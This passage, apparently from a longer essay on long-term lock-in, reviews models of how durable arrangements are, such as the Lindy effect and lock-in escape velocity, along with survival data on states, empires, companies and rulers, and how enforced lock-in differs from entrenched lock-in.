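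Ord proves a more general result. Suppose an arrangement has a constant hazard rate, but we know only that the rate is somewhere between zero and *K*, with every value in that range equally likely. Averaging the survival curves for all these rates gives

*S*(*t*) = (1 − exp(−*Kt*)) / *Kt*

When *t* is large, this is almost exactly 1/*Kt*, which halves each time the age doubles. That is the median version of the Lindy effect, and it arises from rates that never change. If *K* is 0.1 a century, the average hazard is 5 per cent at first, 4.2 per cent after ten centuries and 1 per cent after a hundred.

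How long an arrangement has survived is evidence about the hazard rate it had all along. Ord writes, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." In his example of radioactive material, each isotope decays at a constant rate, so if we know which isotope an atom is, its age doesn't help us predict how much longer it will last. If we don't know, an atom that has lasted a long time probably belongs to a stable isotope and will probably last much longer.

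The result also holds when hazards rise as a power of age. If each arrangement's hazard grows in proportion to its age, and we are uncertain in the same way about how fast it grows, the median remaining life of an old arrangement is still a fixed multiple of its age, about 0.41. A thousand-year-old dynasty could therefore be expected to outlast a new one even if every dynasty becomes more likely to fall as it ages.

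### When age stops being informative

The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially with age, as it does for humans in later life. Differences between individuals then can't offset the decline they all undergo, so an older person has less time left on average than a younger one.

It also fades if no hazard can be lower than some fixed minimum. Suppose the safe kind in the example above has a 1 per cent chance of ending each century. The average hazard then falls towards 1 per cent and stays there, and no arrangement, however old, has a median remaining life of more than about 6,900 years. To expect an arrangement to last a million more years, we have to believe that some arrangements have hazards very close to zero. We can't learn this from ordinary records, because arrangements with a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each century would survive a thousand years 99 times in 100, which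 makes them hard to distinguish from arrangements that cannot end. Their chance of lasting a million years is about one in 20,000.

Other evidence can also make age irrelevant. Someone who has seen life tables compiled from millions of deaths learns little about human mortality from one more person's survival. No such tables exist for world governments, so an observer would learn a lot if one survived its first few centuries, but she would not learn that it had grown stronger.

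### Robustness that wanders

Taleb's *Lindy as a Distance from an Absorbing Barrier* (2024), which Ord describes from an earlier version, offers another explanation of the effect. In this model, every arrangement starts with the same robustness, which then rises or falls at random with equal probability. The arrangement ends if its robustness ever falls to a minimum level, called the absorbing barrier.

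For example, suppose a regime starts three units above the barrier and its robustness typically moves by one unit in a century. Its chance of surviving is 68 per cent over 900 years, 38 per cent over 3,600, 8 per cent over 90,000 and 4 per cent over 360,000. Over such long periods, the chance halves each time the age quadruples, so an old regime's median remaining life is three times its age. This is a much stronger Lindy effect than either of the usual narrow versions. A 200-year-old constitution would have about a one in 70 chance of reaching a million years, compared with one in 5,000 under the median version and one in 25 million under the mean version.

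The regime will still end. *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) describes how a random walk of this kind is almost certain to reach the barrier, even though the expected time until it does is infinite.

In Taleb's account, unlike the case of the thousand arrangements, an old survivor is probably more robust than it was at the start, but its age did not make it so. Ord stresses that robustness was as likely to fall as to rise at every moment, and that a long life is only a sign that it has mostly risen. A society that had become more robust by chance would have no reason to expect that trend to continue.

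A regime truly strengthens if its robustness tends to rise over time. If the regime in the example gained a tenth of a unit each century on average, it would have a 45 per cent chance of never reaching the barrier. If it lost that much instead, it would last 3,000 years on average. Both trends are small compared with the random movement of one unit a century, so they would be very hard to detect in the history of a single regime.

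### Learning from crises

One reason to expect real strengthening is that institutions learn. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) uses this idea to explain why capitalism has survived so many predictions of its end. In its model, each time a known kind of shock returns, its chance of causing collapse is at most a fixed fraction of what it was the time before. If a banking panic had a 10 per cent chance of ending the system the first time, and this chance halved with each later panic, the total chance of panics ending the system would be only 19 per cent, however many there were.

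Ova's main evidence is the speed of the American response to bank failures. In the crisis of 1930–33, 816 days passed between the start of widespread failures and a general backstop for deposits. The gap was 18 days in 2008 and two days in 2023. Faster panics may explain part of the change, since depositors in 2023 could withdraw their money at a speed that was physically impossible in 1930. But depositors lost about $1.3 billion in the first crisis and nothing in 2023, which suggests that the response improved more than the danger grew.

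That is evidence about how much harm a panic does once it starts. Ova acknowledges that banking crises in advanced economies have been more frequent since 1973 than in the preceding decades, and has not calculated whether the overall danger has fallen. Capitalism's survival does not settle that question either. By Ova's count, it has outlasted at least fifteen crises announced as terminal, but if each had carried an 18 per cent risk of collapse, it would still have had a 5 per cent chance of surviving them all.

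Learning from one kind of shock may also be little help against another. The model assumes that it does help, which Ova regards as the model's strongest empirical assumption, naming abrupt climate change as the most likely exception. If each century brought a new kind of shock with a 5 per cent chance of ending the system, even perfect learning about all the old kinds could not extend its half-life beyond about 1,350 years. The government rescues that ended past crises may also contribute to later ones, because firms that expect to be saved have less reason to be careful.

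Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect institutions run by AI to learn in a similar way. They argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that whenever such an institution noticed a mistake, it could adapt to make similar mistakes less likely. This would reduce the risk from mistakes that the institution notices and survives, but it would not protect against a fatal error that nobody has made before.

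### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers may also deliberately use their time in power to extend it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who are very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will hold power for the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure another forty. If this continues, they have reached what he calls lock-in escape velocity, and their hold on power lasts indefinitely. They might also lock in more over time, protecting only their own positions at first and fixing particular laws later.

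He gives several reasons they would continue. Power helps people promote whatever they value, and those who don't defend it may lose it to others. Liberals might also think it reckless to risk a future fascist government, just as fascists might fear a future liberal one.

How long the rulers last depends on their risk of losing power at each stage. This table uses illustrative figures, with each stage twice as long as the one before and a 5 per cent risk in the first stage.

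| Stages completed | Years since the start | Chance of survival if the risk stays at 5% a stage | If the risk halves at each stage | If the risk grows by a tenth at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 310 | 77% | 91% | 73% |
| 17 | 1.3 million | 42% | 90% | 11% |
| 37 | 1.4 trillion | 15% | 90% | nil |

A regime with a constant 5 per cent risk of ending at each stage has a little less than an even chance of lasting over a million years, but its chance of survival still tends to zero as the stages continue. If the risk halves at each stage, about 90 per cent of regimes last forever, because the later risks add up to very little.

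This result depends mostly on each stage being twice as long as the one before. If each stage secured only ten more years, a regime with the same 5 per cent risk per stage would have a 42 per cent chance of lasting 170 years, which is long for a dynasty but far from permanent. With doubling, a constant risk per stage is a much stronger assumption than it looks. The seventeenth stage lasts 655,360 years, so keeping its risk at 5 per cent requires the annual hazard to fall from about one in 200 in the first decade to about one in 13 million. Rulers might reduce the risk of a coup that far, but they would also have to do the same for every other cause of failure, including a change in their own wishes.

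*AGI and Lock-in* describes a more gradual process, in which an institution first invests enough to remain stable for a few decades and then extends this to a few hundred years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this would make lock-in easier to start, because the institution could spread out the cost, develop the technology gradually and put off deciding exactly which values to preserve. Once it had paid for central enforcement of agreements and continuous checks on its AI systems, another large gain in stability might be cheap. But they note that other factors could make each further gain more expensive, and the last column of the table shows how much that could matter.

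The process could begin before anyone has the means to complete it. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may already have started such a process, if the country wins a race to superintelligent AI and builds its liberal ideals into institutions that AI enforces. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he also describes a more hopeful version, in which a society uses a short period of reflection to arrange a longer one.

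Historical examples can mislead, because winnowing affects them too. MacAskill lists recent governments that have entrenched and extended their power. If many leaders try to do this and a few succeed by luck, each secure period in the successful cases will seem to have produced the next. To show that it did, one would need to take everyone who held power securely for ten years and count how many used those years to gain another twenty.

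### Must a society settle eventually?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a society with a fixed yearly chance of stabilising will almost certainly do so eventually. This can happen even if nobody tries to make an arrangement last. Suppose a society chooses an arrangement at random, and chooses again at random whenever one ends. Of the available arrangements, 80 per cent have a 10 per cent chance of ending each century, and the other 20 per cent cannot end. The society will keep replacing arrangements until it happens to choose a permanent one. This takes 4,000 years on average, and there is an 89 per cent chance that it will have happened within 10,000 years.

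The example assumes that some arrangements have no exit. If a society enters stable states at a rate of 1 per cent a century and leaves them at the same rate, it will spend only half its time in them over the long run. If it leaves at a tenth of that rate, it will spend 91 per cent of its time in them. Much rarer exits hardly affect the argument over ordinary timescales, though they rule out strict permanence. One example is the competition from aliens that Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, expects in roughly a billion years.

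In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik argues that agents with goals have a strong incentive to stop those goals from drifting. But he thinks this would be very difficult in complicated systems, especially chaotic ones, and is unsure whether even a superintelligent civilisation would manage it. If his doubt is justified, there may be no stable values to find. A society that kept replacing its arrangements would still drift towards the most durable kind available, but that kind might last only a few thousand years.

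The society also has to survive long enough to reach a stable state. If each century it has a 1 per cent chance of reaching one and a 0.5 per cent chance of going extinct, it has a one-in-three chance of going extinct first. Finnveden and his colleagues count extinction as a form of lock-in, so the argument still succeeds on their definition, but its conclusion is much less interesting. The argument also does not show that present values will be the ones that last. Tomasik expects that they may drift a long way before any civilisation fixes its goals.

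### Telling strengthening from winnowing

Records of how long arrangements lasted cannot by themselves distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose that each treaty in a large group has its own constant hazard, and that these hazards average 10 per cent a century and follow an exponential distribution, with low hazards more common than high ones. Half of the treaties will last at least a thousand years and a quarter will last at least three thousand. Suppose instead that the treaties are identical, and that each one's hazard falls with age, from 10 per cent a century initially to 5 per cent after a thousand years and 2.5 per cent after three thousand. The survival curve is the same in both cases, so a historian could not tell which group she was looking at even with a perfect record of how long a million treaties lasted.

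Ord suggests two kinds of evidence that would distinguish strengthening from winnowing. Researchers could inspect individual cases closely enough to see how vulnerable each is, or run repeated trials on the same case. Winnowing lowers the average hazard rate only by removing members, so if researchers followed a set of treaties, none of which ended, and found that each became harder to break, they would have found strengthening. They would need a measure of vulnerability other than survival, such as how many states would have to defect before a treaty collapsed, or how much damage similar crises did to it at different ages. Ova's figures for deposit guarantees are a small example of this approach, since they follow one country's response to one kind of shock, but three crises are too few to establish a trend.

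Treaties that lapse and are signed again could help show whether treaties strengthen with age. Suppose one lasts three thousand years, lapses, and is then renewed on the same terms. If each treaty has a constant hazard but some are safer than others, its long first life suggests that it was one of the safer ones, and its expected hazard on renewal is 5 per cent a century. If treaties are identical and strengthen with age, and renewal resets them, its hazard returns to 10 per cent. Finding 10 per cent would therefore be good evidence of strengthening, but 5 per cent would be harder to interpret, because the governments might have kept their inspectors and experience from the first treaty, so that renewal did not fully reset it.

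Such comparisons might be easier for institutions run by AI, if they kept exact copies of their original systems. Researchers could then try the same bribes, threats and arguments on an unused copy and on one that had served for fifty years. A difference in how often the two gave way would show whether service had strengthened or weakened the system, even if the institution had looked stable from outside.

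## How long states, constitutions, companies and rulers have lasted

Researchers have collected the start and end dates of hundreds of states, thousands of companies and several long lines of rulers. They study these lifespans with survival analysis, the statistics that medical researchers use to find how the risk of death changes with age. In most of these records, the hazard rate does not fall with age, as it should if arrangements generally became more durable as they lasted.

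### Premodern states

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed and then levelled off. The researchers' main dataset, MOROS, provided 324 states from before 1800. Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, reports in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that they found the same pattern in 291 polities from Seshat, a separate database that archaeologists and historians maintain. The risk still rose when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because families lose power or fight over the succession.

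Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, defines a state as a set of central institutions that extract resources from the people of a territory by coercion and impose rules on them. He counts a state as having ended when experts roughly agree that its form, function or sovereignty has changed significantly. This can mean the collapse of a whole society, but it also includes Rome's change from republic to empire and the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another.

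According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, a state's risk of collapse stops rising after about two centuries, whereas a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years. A few states can therefore last much longer than the rest, while few people live past 100.

When the most fragile states collapse first, the average risk among the survivors can only fall, so the rise suggests that some states did become more fragile with age. The risk may have levelled off after two centuries because states stopped becoming more fragile, or because the collapse of the most fragile states offset the growing fragility of the rest.

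Scheffer and his colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity may weaken states over time. Lifespans alone can't confirm this. Evidence that follows the same societies over time is a better test, and Kemp cites some from two groups of early societies, the first farmers of Europe and the Pueblo peoples of the American south-west. Both recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before they collapsed. The Pueblo crises came in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, on average 195 years apart. But Scheffer told Wageningen University's magazine, Resource, that such data do not exist for most premodern states (*Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan*, 2023).

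### Empires

An earlier study, *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011), concluded that an empire's rate of collapse did not depend on its age. It covered 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, which lasted about 220 years on average.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. He defines an empire as a ruling polity that can enforce its laws on one or more subordinate ones. The mean lifespan was 298 years and the median was 210, close to the 207 expected under a constant hazard with that mean. A statistical test found no significant difference between the lifespans and those expected under a constant hazard.

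Ciliberti points out that this does not prove the hazard was constant. The test could easily miss the kind of ageing that Scheffer and his colleagues describe. Suppose an empire's hazard doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent a year over its first two centuries and then stays there. The share of empires still standing at any age would differ by at most seven percentage points from the share under a constant hazard with the same mean lifetime. To reject a constant hazard, the test would need a gap of more than ten points with 168 empires, and about 21 points with 41. The studies may therefore not conflict.

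Ciliberti's result also depends on a few very long-lived cases. Under a constant hazard, the standard deviation of the lifespans should equal their mean, and his figures are close, at 310 and 298 years respectively. But his two longest-lived entries, the Pandyan dynasty of south India and Elam in Iran, each lasted around 2,000 years. Without them, the standard deviation would fall to about 250 years and the mean to 277. This isn't evidence of ageing, because removing the longest lives would reduce the spread of any sample, but it does show how much two entries can affect the result. Kemp left Elam and 29 other polities out of MOROS because of doubts about their dates or about whether they were states.

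Kemp also mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties between 221 BCE and 1912 whose lifespans followed a power law, which would mean that their hazard fell with age. Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, told Washington State University that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of around 300 years, which he regards as a sign of ageing. With so few cases, neither pattern is strong evidence. If the 22 dynasties had followed one another without overlapping, they would have lasted 97 years on average. Even with a constant hazard, a mean of 97 years implies that about one of the 22 would last more than 300 years, with about a 36 per cent chance that none would.

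A young empire's size gives little warning of its collapse. Ciliberti measured size by counting the modern countries each empire covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to about one and a half times their starting size and stayed there until they fell, while longer-lived ones shrank noticeably before the end.

### Constitutional orders

A state can outlive many forms of government. Cherif and Barley (2010), in *Cliophysics*, measured how long these forms last, using scores that run from fully autocratic to fully democratic. Between 1946 and 2008, autocracies lasted 10.7 years on average and democracies 10.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Regimes that mixed the two lasted only 5.0 years on average. These figures describe how countries were governed in practice. A written constitution can last longer, because it can remain formally in force after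 a coup has made it meaningless.

Cherif and Barley then fitted a separate hazard curve to each of 48 African countries. The curve was U-shaped in 11 countries. Cherif and Barley interpret this as a dangerous period for a new regime, followed by a calmer one as it wins over or isolates its opponents, and then a rising risk as it loses legitimacy. In about half of the countries, the risk rose to a peak and then fell (they give the number as 27 in one place and 24 in another). In the rest, the risk either rose throughout, as in Zimbabwe, or fell throughout, as in Tanzania.

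This variety may be largely due to small samples. If the 295 regimes behind the average lifespans all come from these 48 countries, there are only about six per country. Each curve has three adjustable parameters, so a small change in six observations can greatly change its shape. The averages across all the countries are more reliable, and they suggest that being partly democratic and partly autocratic puts a regime at greater risk than being a democracy or an autocracy.

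For premodern states, the form of government seems to have mattered less. Scheffer told *Resource* that their chances of survival differed very little between constitutional forms.

### Companies

Researchers have proposed several ways a company's age might affect its risk of failure. New companies may be the most vulnerable because they lack experience and business relationships, or their starting capital may protect them at first, so that the danger comes a little later. Old companies may accumulate rules that make them slow to change, or become so specialised that they fail when the market changes.

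*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) tested these ideas on more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. A company's life began when it first reported sales to the database and ended when it stopped reporting them. The hazard was roughly constant and the half-life was about ten years, regardless of business sector. Slightly fewer companies died in their first few years than a constant hazard would predict, which gives some support to the idea that starting capital protects new companies.

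The estimated half-life depends on whether it includes companies that were still alive in 2009. When Daepp and colleagues counted only companies that had died, the half-life was 7 years, but this leaves out the longest lives. Including the survivors raised it to between 10 and 12 years. The early records are also a problem because they show hardly any companies dying before 1975, but excluding those years changed the half-life by less than two years.

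These results are weak evidence about new companies, because a company has usually survived its riskiest years before it sells shares to the public, and the sale gives it new capital. Daepp and colleagues also found that companies that were larger when they entered the database tended to last longer, so the constant hazard is an average across companies with different prospects.

### Emperors and dictators

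Haywood, Estate Khmaladze and Ray Brownrigg found that the reigns of Chinese emperors between 221 BCE and 1911 ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood reports that the emperors did not become less secure as they grew old, although rulers might be expected to.

*Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2021) examines how long Roman emperors ruled before dying violently. Of the 69 who ruled the united empire up to the death of Theodosius in 395, 43 died by murder, suicide or in battle. The researchers counted emperors who died naturally only as having avoided a violent death until then. On their fitted curve, the rate of violent death falls from about 27 per cent a year at the end of the first year to 1.4 per cent just before the end of the thirteenth. It then jumps back to about 27 per cent and falls again.

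The early fall in the hazard rate suggests that emperors strengthened their position, but some of the fall could have occurred because the more vulnerable emperors were removed first. Ramos and colleagues also found that emperors who inherited the throne lasted longer than those who came to power in other ways.

The later jump in risk depends on fewer cases, because fewer than half of the emperors reached their thirteenth year. It is also partly a result of the model, which allows the risk to change abruptly at one point. In an earlier model of the same data, the risk rose more smoothly from about the eleventh year to a peak at the fifteenth. When Ramos and colleagues included the Byzantine emperors, for a total of 175, the better of the two models they compared had four such points. So there is no good reason to treat thirteen years as a natural limit on a ruler's security.

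Ramos and colleagues also cite work by Cuaresma and others on 106 dictators between 1875 and 2004, who held power for 12.3 years on average. Twelve of them, about 11 per cent, fell within their first year. With a constant hazard rate and the same average time in power, we would expect about eight. The difference would fit with new dictators being especially vulnerable, but it could easily be chance.

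### The rates compared

The table gives each hazard rate as the number of endings per century of existence. For most rows, this is 100 divided by the mean lifespan in years. For the premodern states, that lifespan is the 200-year average in Resource's headline. If the risk were constant, a rate of 0.5 would mean a 39 per cent chance of ending within a century. A rate of 7 would mean about seven endings in a century if a successor immediately replaced each one that ended.

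| What lasted | What counted as an ending | Endings per century | Risk as age increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 324 premodern states | Major change of form, function or sovereignty | about 0.5 | Rose for two centuries, then levelled off |
| 41 ancient empires | End of the empire | 0.45 | Constant |
| 168 empires | End of the empire | 0.34 | Constant |
| Autocracies, 1946–2008 | Change in the form of government | 9.4 | Differed between countries |
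| Democracies, 1946–2008 | Change in the form of government | 9.8 | Differed between countries |
| Mixed regimes, 1946–2008 | Change in the form of government | 20 | Differed between countries |
| North American public companies | End of sales reports | 5 to 10 | Roughly constant |
| Chinese emperors | End of the reign | 6.9 | Constant |
| Roman emperors to 395, first 13 years | Violent death only | 5.9 | Fell |
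| 106 dictators | Loss of power | 8.1 | Perhaps highest in the first year |

The tenfold to twentyfold difference in durability between states and companies in these figures depends heavily on what counts as the end of a company. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45 per cent of the company deaths, and the business often continues under its new owner. Bankruptcy and liquidation together account for only 8 per cent. If we counted only those, the rate for companies would be about 0.5 per century, the same as for premodern states. That figure is probably too low, because some of the companies that disappeared for other or unknown reasons may also have failed.

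The Roman and Chinese figures are not comparable either, because the Roman one leaves out emperors who died of natural causes, while the Chinese one includes every reign that ended. The rate for modern regimes comes from data covering only 62 years, too short a period to observe any regime lasting a century.

### One empire or twenty-two dynasties

Chinese history shows how much a hazard rate can depend on how the arrangement is described. Rule by an emperor lasted from 221 BCE to 1912 and ended once, a rate of about 0.05 per century. The rate is about 1 per century for rule by a particular dynasty, of which there were 22, and about 7 for rule by a particular emperor. The highest rate is nearly 150 times the lowest, though all three describe the same government over the same 2,132 years.

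Historians are inconsistent about when one state ends and another begins. Ciliberti's data count each Chinese dynasty separately but treat the Roman Empire as one entity for more than a thousand years, despite dozens of murdered emperors and several changes of ruling family. He argues that this does not affect his results much. That may be true of the average, but if he had treated Rome like China, it would have added many short lifespans to the data instead of one long one.

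Historians may agree on what the arrangement is but disagree about when it ended. The Byzantine Empire might have ended in 1453, when Constantinople fell to the Ottomans, or in 1204, when crusaders sacked the city and divided the empire's territories. Kemp notes that one could also date the end to the seventh century, when the empire lost much of its land to the Islamic caliphates. Counting from the death of Theodosius in 395, these dates give the empire a lifespan of 1,058 years, 809 years or about 250 years, respectively.

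Kemp and his colleagues used both early and late estimates for the start and end of each state to test whether disputes over these dates affected their result. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, also describes a stricter version of MOROS, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. A coup that replaces one ruling family with another therefore does not end the state. This version would be better for studying whether a country can stay independent, but of little use for studying how long a set of rulers or values lasts.

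Uncertain dates distort estimates most for young states. A twenty-year error matters little for a state that lasted five centuries, but it could double or nearly erase the recorded life of one that lasted only twenty or thirty years. The claim that states are safest when new depends on these short-lived cases.

### Missing short lives

Short-lived states may also be missing from the record. MOROS includes only polities whose institutions could work without relying on a ruler's charisma. This is a sensible definition of a state, but it may exclude kingdoms that fell apart when their founders died, which would make new states look safer than they were.

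For example, suppose that states have a constant hazard and a mean lifespan of 200 years, but historians record only half of those that end within their first 25 years. The true risk of ending in that period is 12 per cent, but the records would show 6 per cent. The recorded risk would then double over the next 25 years, even though the true risk had not risen with age.

This bias could explain a rise in the first few decades, but probably not one that continues for two centuries. That would require historians to also miss states that lasted 150 years more often than those that lasted 250. MOROS and Seshat agree, which is some reassurance, but both depend on what ancient societies wrote down or built, and they overlap because Kemp used Seshat as a source. The finding that premodern states became more fragile as they aged is therefore reasonably well supported, but the size of the effect is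 uncertain.

### The oldest survivors

Ciliberti's data on 168 empires provide a test of the median version of the Lindy effect, in which the chance of survival halves whenever age doubles. Of these empires, 84 lasted at least 210 years. The median version predicts that about 18 of those 84 would reach their thousandth year and a constant hazard predicts about six, while the actual number was about five. A long-lived empire's expected remaining life was therefore far shorter than its age would suggest, which counts against applying MacAskill's image of cooling glass to empires in general.

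We know much less about what happens after a thousand years. If the two oldest empires lasted 2,000 years each and the other three about 1,070, the five lasted a combined 2,200 years or so past their first thousand. All five ended, which gives a rate of about 0.23 endings per century, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.07 and 0.5. An empire that had reached a thousand years would have a half-life of about 1,000 more years at the lower rate and about 140 at the higher one.

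Extending a company hazard rate beyond the data can be misleading. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if the world had 100 million companies, each with a hazard of 0.1 a year, about 4,500 would survive for a century and none for two. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for hundreds of years. The Japanese firm Kongo Gumi, reputedly the oldest, dated from 578 and went into liquidation only in 2006. Either these companies were always much safer than the typical public company in North America, or they became safer over time. An average rate from sixty years of data would not reveal either pattern.

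The same data can also support very different forecasts. One curve fitted by Daepp and colleagues includes a fixed share of companies that were still alive at the end of the period. If we treated that share as immortal, about 7.6 per cent of companies would survive for a century. If we assumed instead that every company eventually died, at the curve's hazard of 0.074 a year, 0.06 per cent would. Both forecasts are consistent with a half-life of roughly ten years, but they differ more than a hundredfold after a century.

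Even a perfect historical record would be far too short to show that an arrangement had even odds of lasting a million years. Those odds require a hazard of about 0.00007 per century, roughly 5,000 times lower than the average for Ciliberti's empires. To be 95 per cent confident of a rate that low from survival alone, we would have to observe similar arrangements for a total of 4.3 million years without any ending. Ciliberti's empires lasted about 50,000 years in total, and all of them ended.

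The historical rates come from governments that depended on mortal rulers and on soldiers and officials who could desert. Scheffer told Resource that modern technology and economic cooperation might make today's states more stable than their predecessors, but that their lifespans might also follow the old pattern. His team left modern states out partly because most have not yet ended and partly because they work so differently. The rates are even harder to apply to a government run by AI, since none has existed. History can suggest which dangers such a government would have to remove, but whether it could remove them depends on the technology.

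## Enforced lock-in and entrenched lock-in compared

We can tell enforced lock-in from entrenched lock-in by asking what would happen if enforcement stopped tomorrow. Suppose the police stayed at home, the courts stopped punishing dissent, the cameras were switched off, and everyone knew it. An enforced arrangement would soon end, while an entrenched one would carry on much as before.

Many arrangements are partly enforced and partly entrenched. A state religion might have a 2 per cent chance of ending each century while the government punishes people who leave it, and a 10 per cent chance if the punishments stopped. Over one century the religion is mostly entrenched, since it would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving without punishment. Over two thousand years it depends heavily on enforcement, since its chance of lasting that long is 67 per cent with punishment and 12 per cent without.

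### Ord's three dystopias

In *The Precipice*, Ord describes three kinds of dystopia that humanity might never escape. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes the world it wants on everyone else. In an undesired dystopia, people dislike their world, but the structure of society makes it almost impossible for them to coordinate a way out. In a desired dystopia, people are mistaken about what is good, so they want the world they have even though it falls far short of what they could have achieved.

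Only the enforced dystopia would be likely to end if enforcement stopped. Undesired and desired dystopias are both entrenched, but they would need different remedies. If every country spent half its income on weapons because none dared to disarm first, a trustworthy way to disarm together could end this undesired dystopia within a few years. Better coordination would not help in a desired dystopia, such as a world where everyone revered a cruel religion, because people would use it to protect the religion.

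Most real cases mix force with habit. According to The Nation's *Empire Falls*, the Kremlin largely imposed the communist revolutions of Eastern Europe in the 1940s and 1950s. By the 1980s, most people there had spent their whole adult lives under communism, and many had built careers within it. Citizens also helped enforce the system, because anyone who applauded a speech to stay out of trouble made it harder for others not to applaud.

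### Why a hated regime can look solid

The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolution on the difference between what people want and what they say they want. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he assumes that each person publicly supports either the government or the opposition. The rewards for supporting a side grow with the number of others on that side. People lose some of their integrity when they pretend to hold a view, and they lose more the further the view is from their own. Nobody expects to change the outcome alone, so people weigh only these personal gains and losses.

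A simplified version with invented numbers shows what follows. Let each person's private opposition to the government run from 0 to 1, where anyone above 0.5 would vote against it in a secret ballot. Let *S* be the share of people who already oppose it openly. Suppose that the rewards and punishments on offer lead a person to join them when her private opposition exceeds

1 − *S*/2

If nobody opposes the government openly, nobody will start. If half the population does, everyone above 0.75 joins.

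Private opposition ranges evenly from 0.4 to 1 in one hypothetical country, A, and from 0.6 to 1 in another, B. In both, everyone supports the government in public. Then 1 per cent of the population takes to the streets over a local grievance. In Country A, a protest of that size keeps only 0.8 per cent on the streets, and it dwindles to nothing. In Country B, it draws out 1.25 per cent, which draws out about 1.6 per cent, and so on. After ten such steps only 9 per cent are protesting, but after eleven more everyone is. In a secret ballot beforehand, 83 per cent of people in Country A and everyone in Country B would have voted against the government.

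The model can also represent the end of enforcement. Suppose that without the government's rewards and punishments, people join the opposition when their private opposition exceeds 0.75 − *S*/2. The government of Country A, which survived the protest, then loses all its support in three steps. But if private opposition there had ranged from 0 to 0.7, the government would have been entrenched, because nobody would have joined the opposition even though 29 per cent would have voted against it.

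Kuran collected evidence that well-informed people failed to foresee several revolutions. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, the CIA concluded in a study that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. The British ambassador to Russia reported some disorders, "but nothing serious", three days before the monarchy ended in 1917.

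Kuran applied the same theory to the fall of communism in *Now out of Never*, arguing that East Europeans who hid their dislike of their governments misled even one another about the chances of an uprising. Outsiders were no better informed. The two German states united in October 1990, but only 23 per cent of respondents in a 1989 German survey, reproduced by the German Historical Institute, had expected this in the foreseeable future.

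These cases do not show how often enforced regimes end suddenly, because Kuran chose revolutions that had surprised people. He notes that long civil wars bring down other regimes gradually. The theory is also hard to test afterwards, since people who change sides have good reason to claim they had always hated the old government.

doc.surf's *peaceful revolution* attributes the collapse of 1989 partly to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to abandon intervention in Eastern Europe. Several governments fell within months once outside enforcement stopped, which suggests that their lock-in had been mainly enforced. It is harder to tell how much of the speed of the collapse came from hidden preferences and how much from the loss of Soviet protection.

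### Upkeep, exits and warning signs

Enforced lock-in needs constant funding, because a government has to pay its police every year, and pay them well enough that they don't side with the people they are watching. Entrenched lock-in needs no enforcement budget, but it can still be expensive. The countries that are afraid to disarm spend half their income on weapons, and none of them could safely save that money by disarming alone.

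Enforcers can end an enforced arrangement by refusing to enforce it. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* describes how the Romanian army reluctantly repressed the uprising in December 1989 until it realised that the regime could not be saved. An entrenched arrangement usually has no such group. Many people have to change together, although the experiments on naming conventions suggest that a committed minority can sometimes get everyone else to switch.

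How quickly a lock-in ends depends more on whether people copy one another than on whether anyone forces them. Enforcement is only loosely linked to sudden endings, and entrenchment to gradual ones. Kopstein, in *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany*, argues that otherwise powerless workers wore down the East German state over four decades, which made overthrowing it an appealing strategy in the first place. On his account, the state's sudden end followed a slow decline. Some entrenched arrangements can also change quickly. If people keep to a standard only because others do, most of them may switch within a few years once enough have started.

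Weakness is harder to see in enforced lock-in, where the government punishes dissent. Its military strength is visible, but people have good reason to hide that they wouldn't defend it, so even the rulers may misjudge their support. People can usually criticize an entrenched arrangement safely, so a pollster could find out how many want to leave. But polls would reveal little if nobody had ever thought of the alternatives.

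### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI strengthens enforcement comes from Chinese police purchases of facial-recognition systems. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. They found that when local unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

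Police buy facial recognition where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if cameras caused protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict when an area was likely to see unrest, based on local weather, such as thunder and rain, and on unrest elsewhere in the country. Then they checked whether the same conditions produced less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition.

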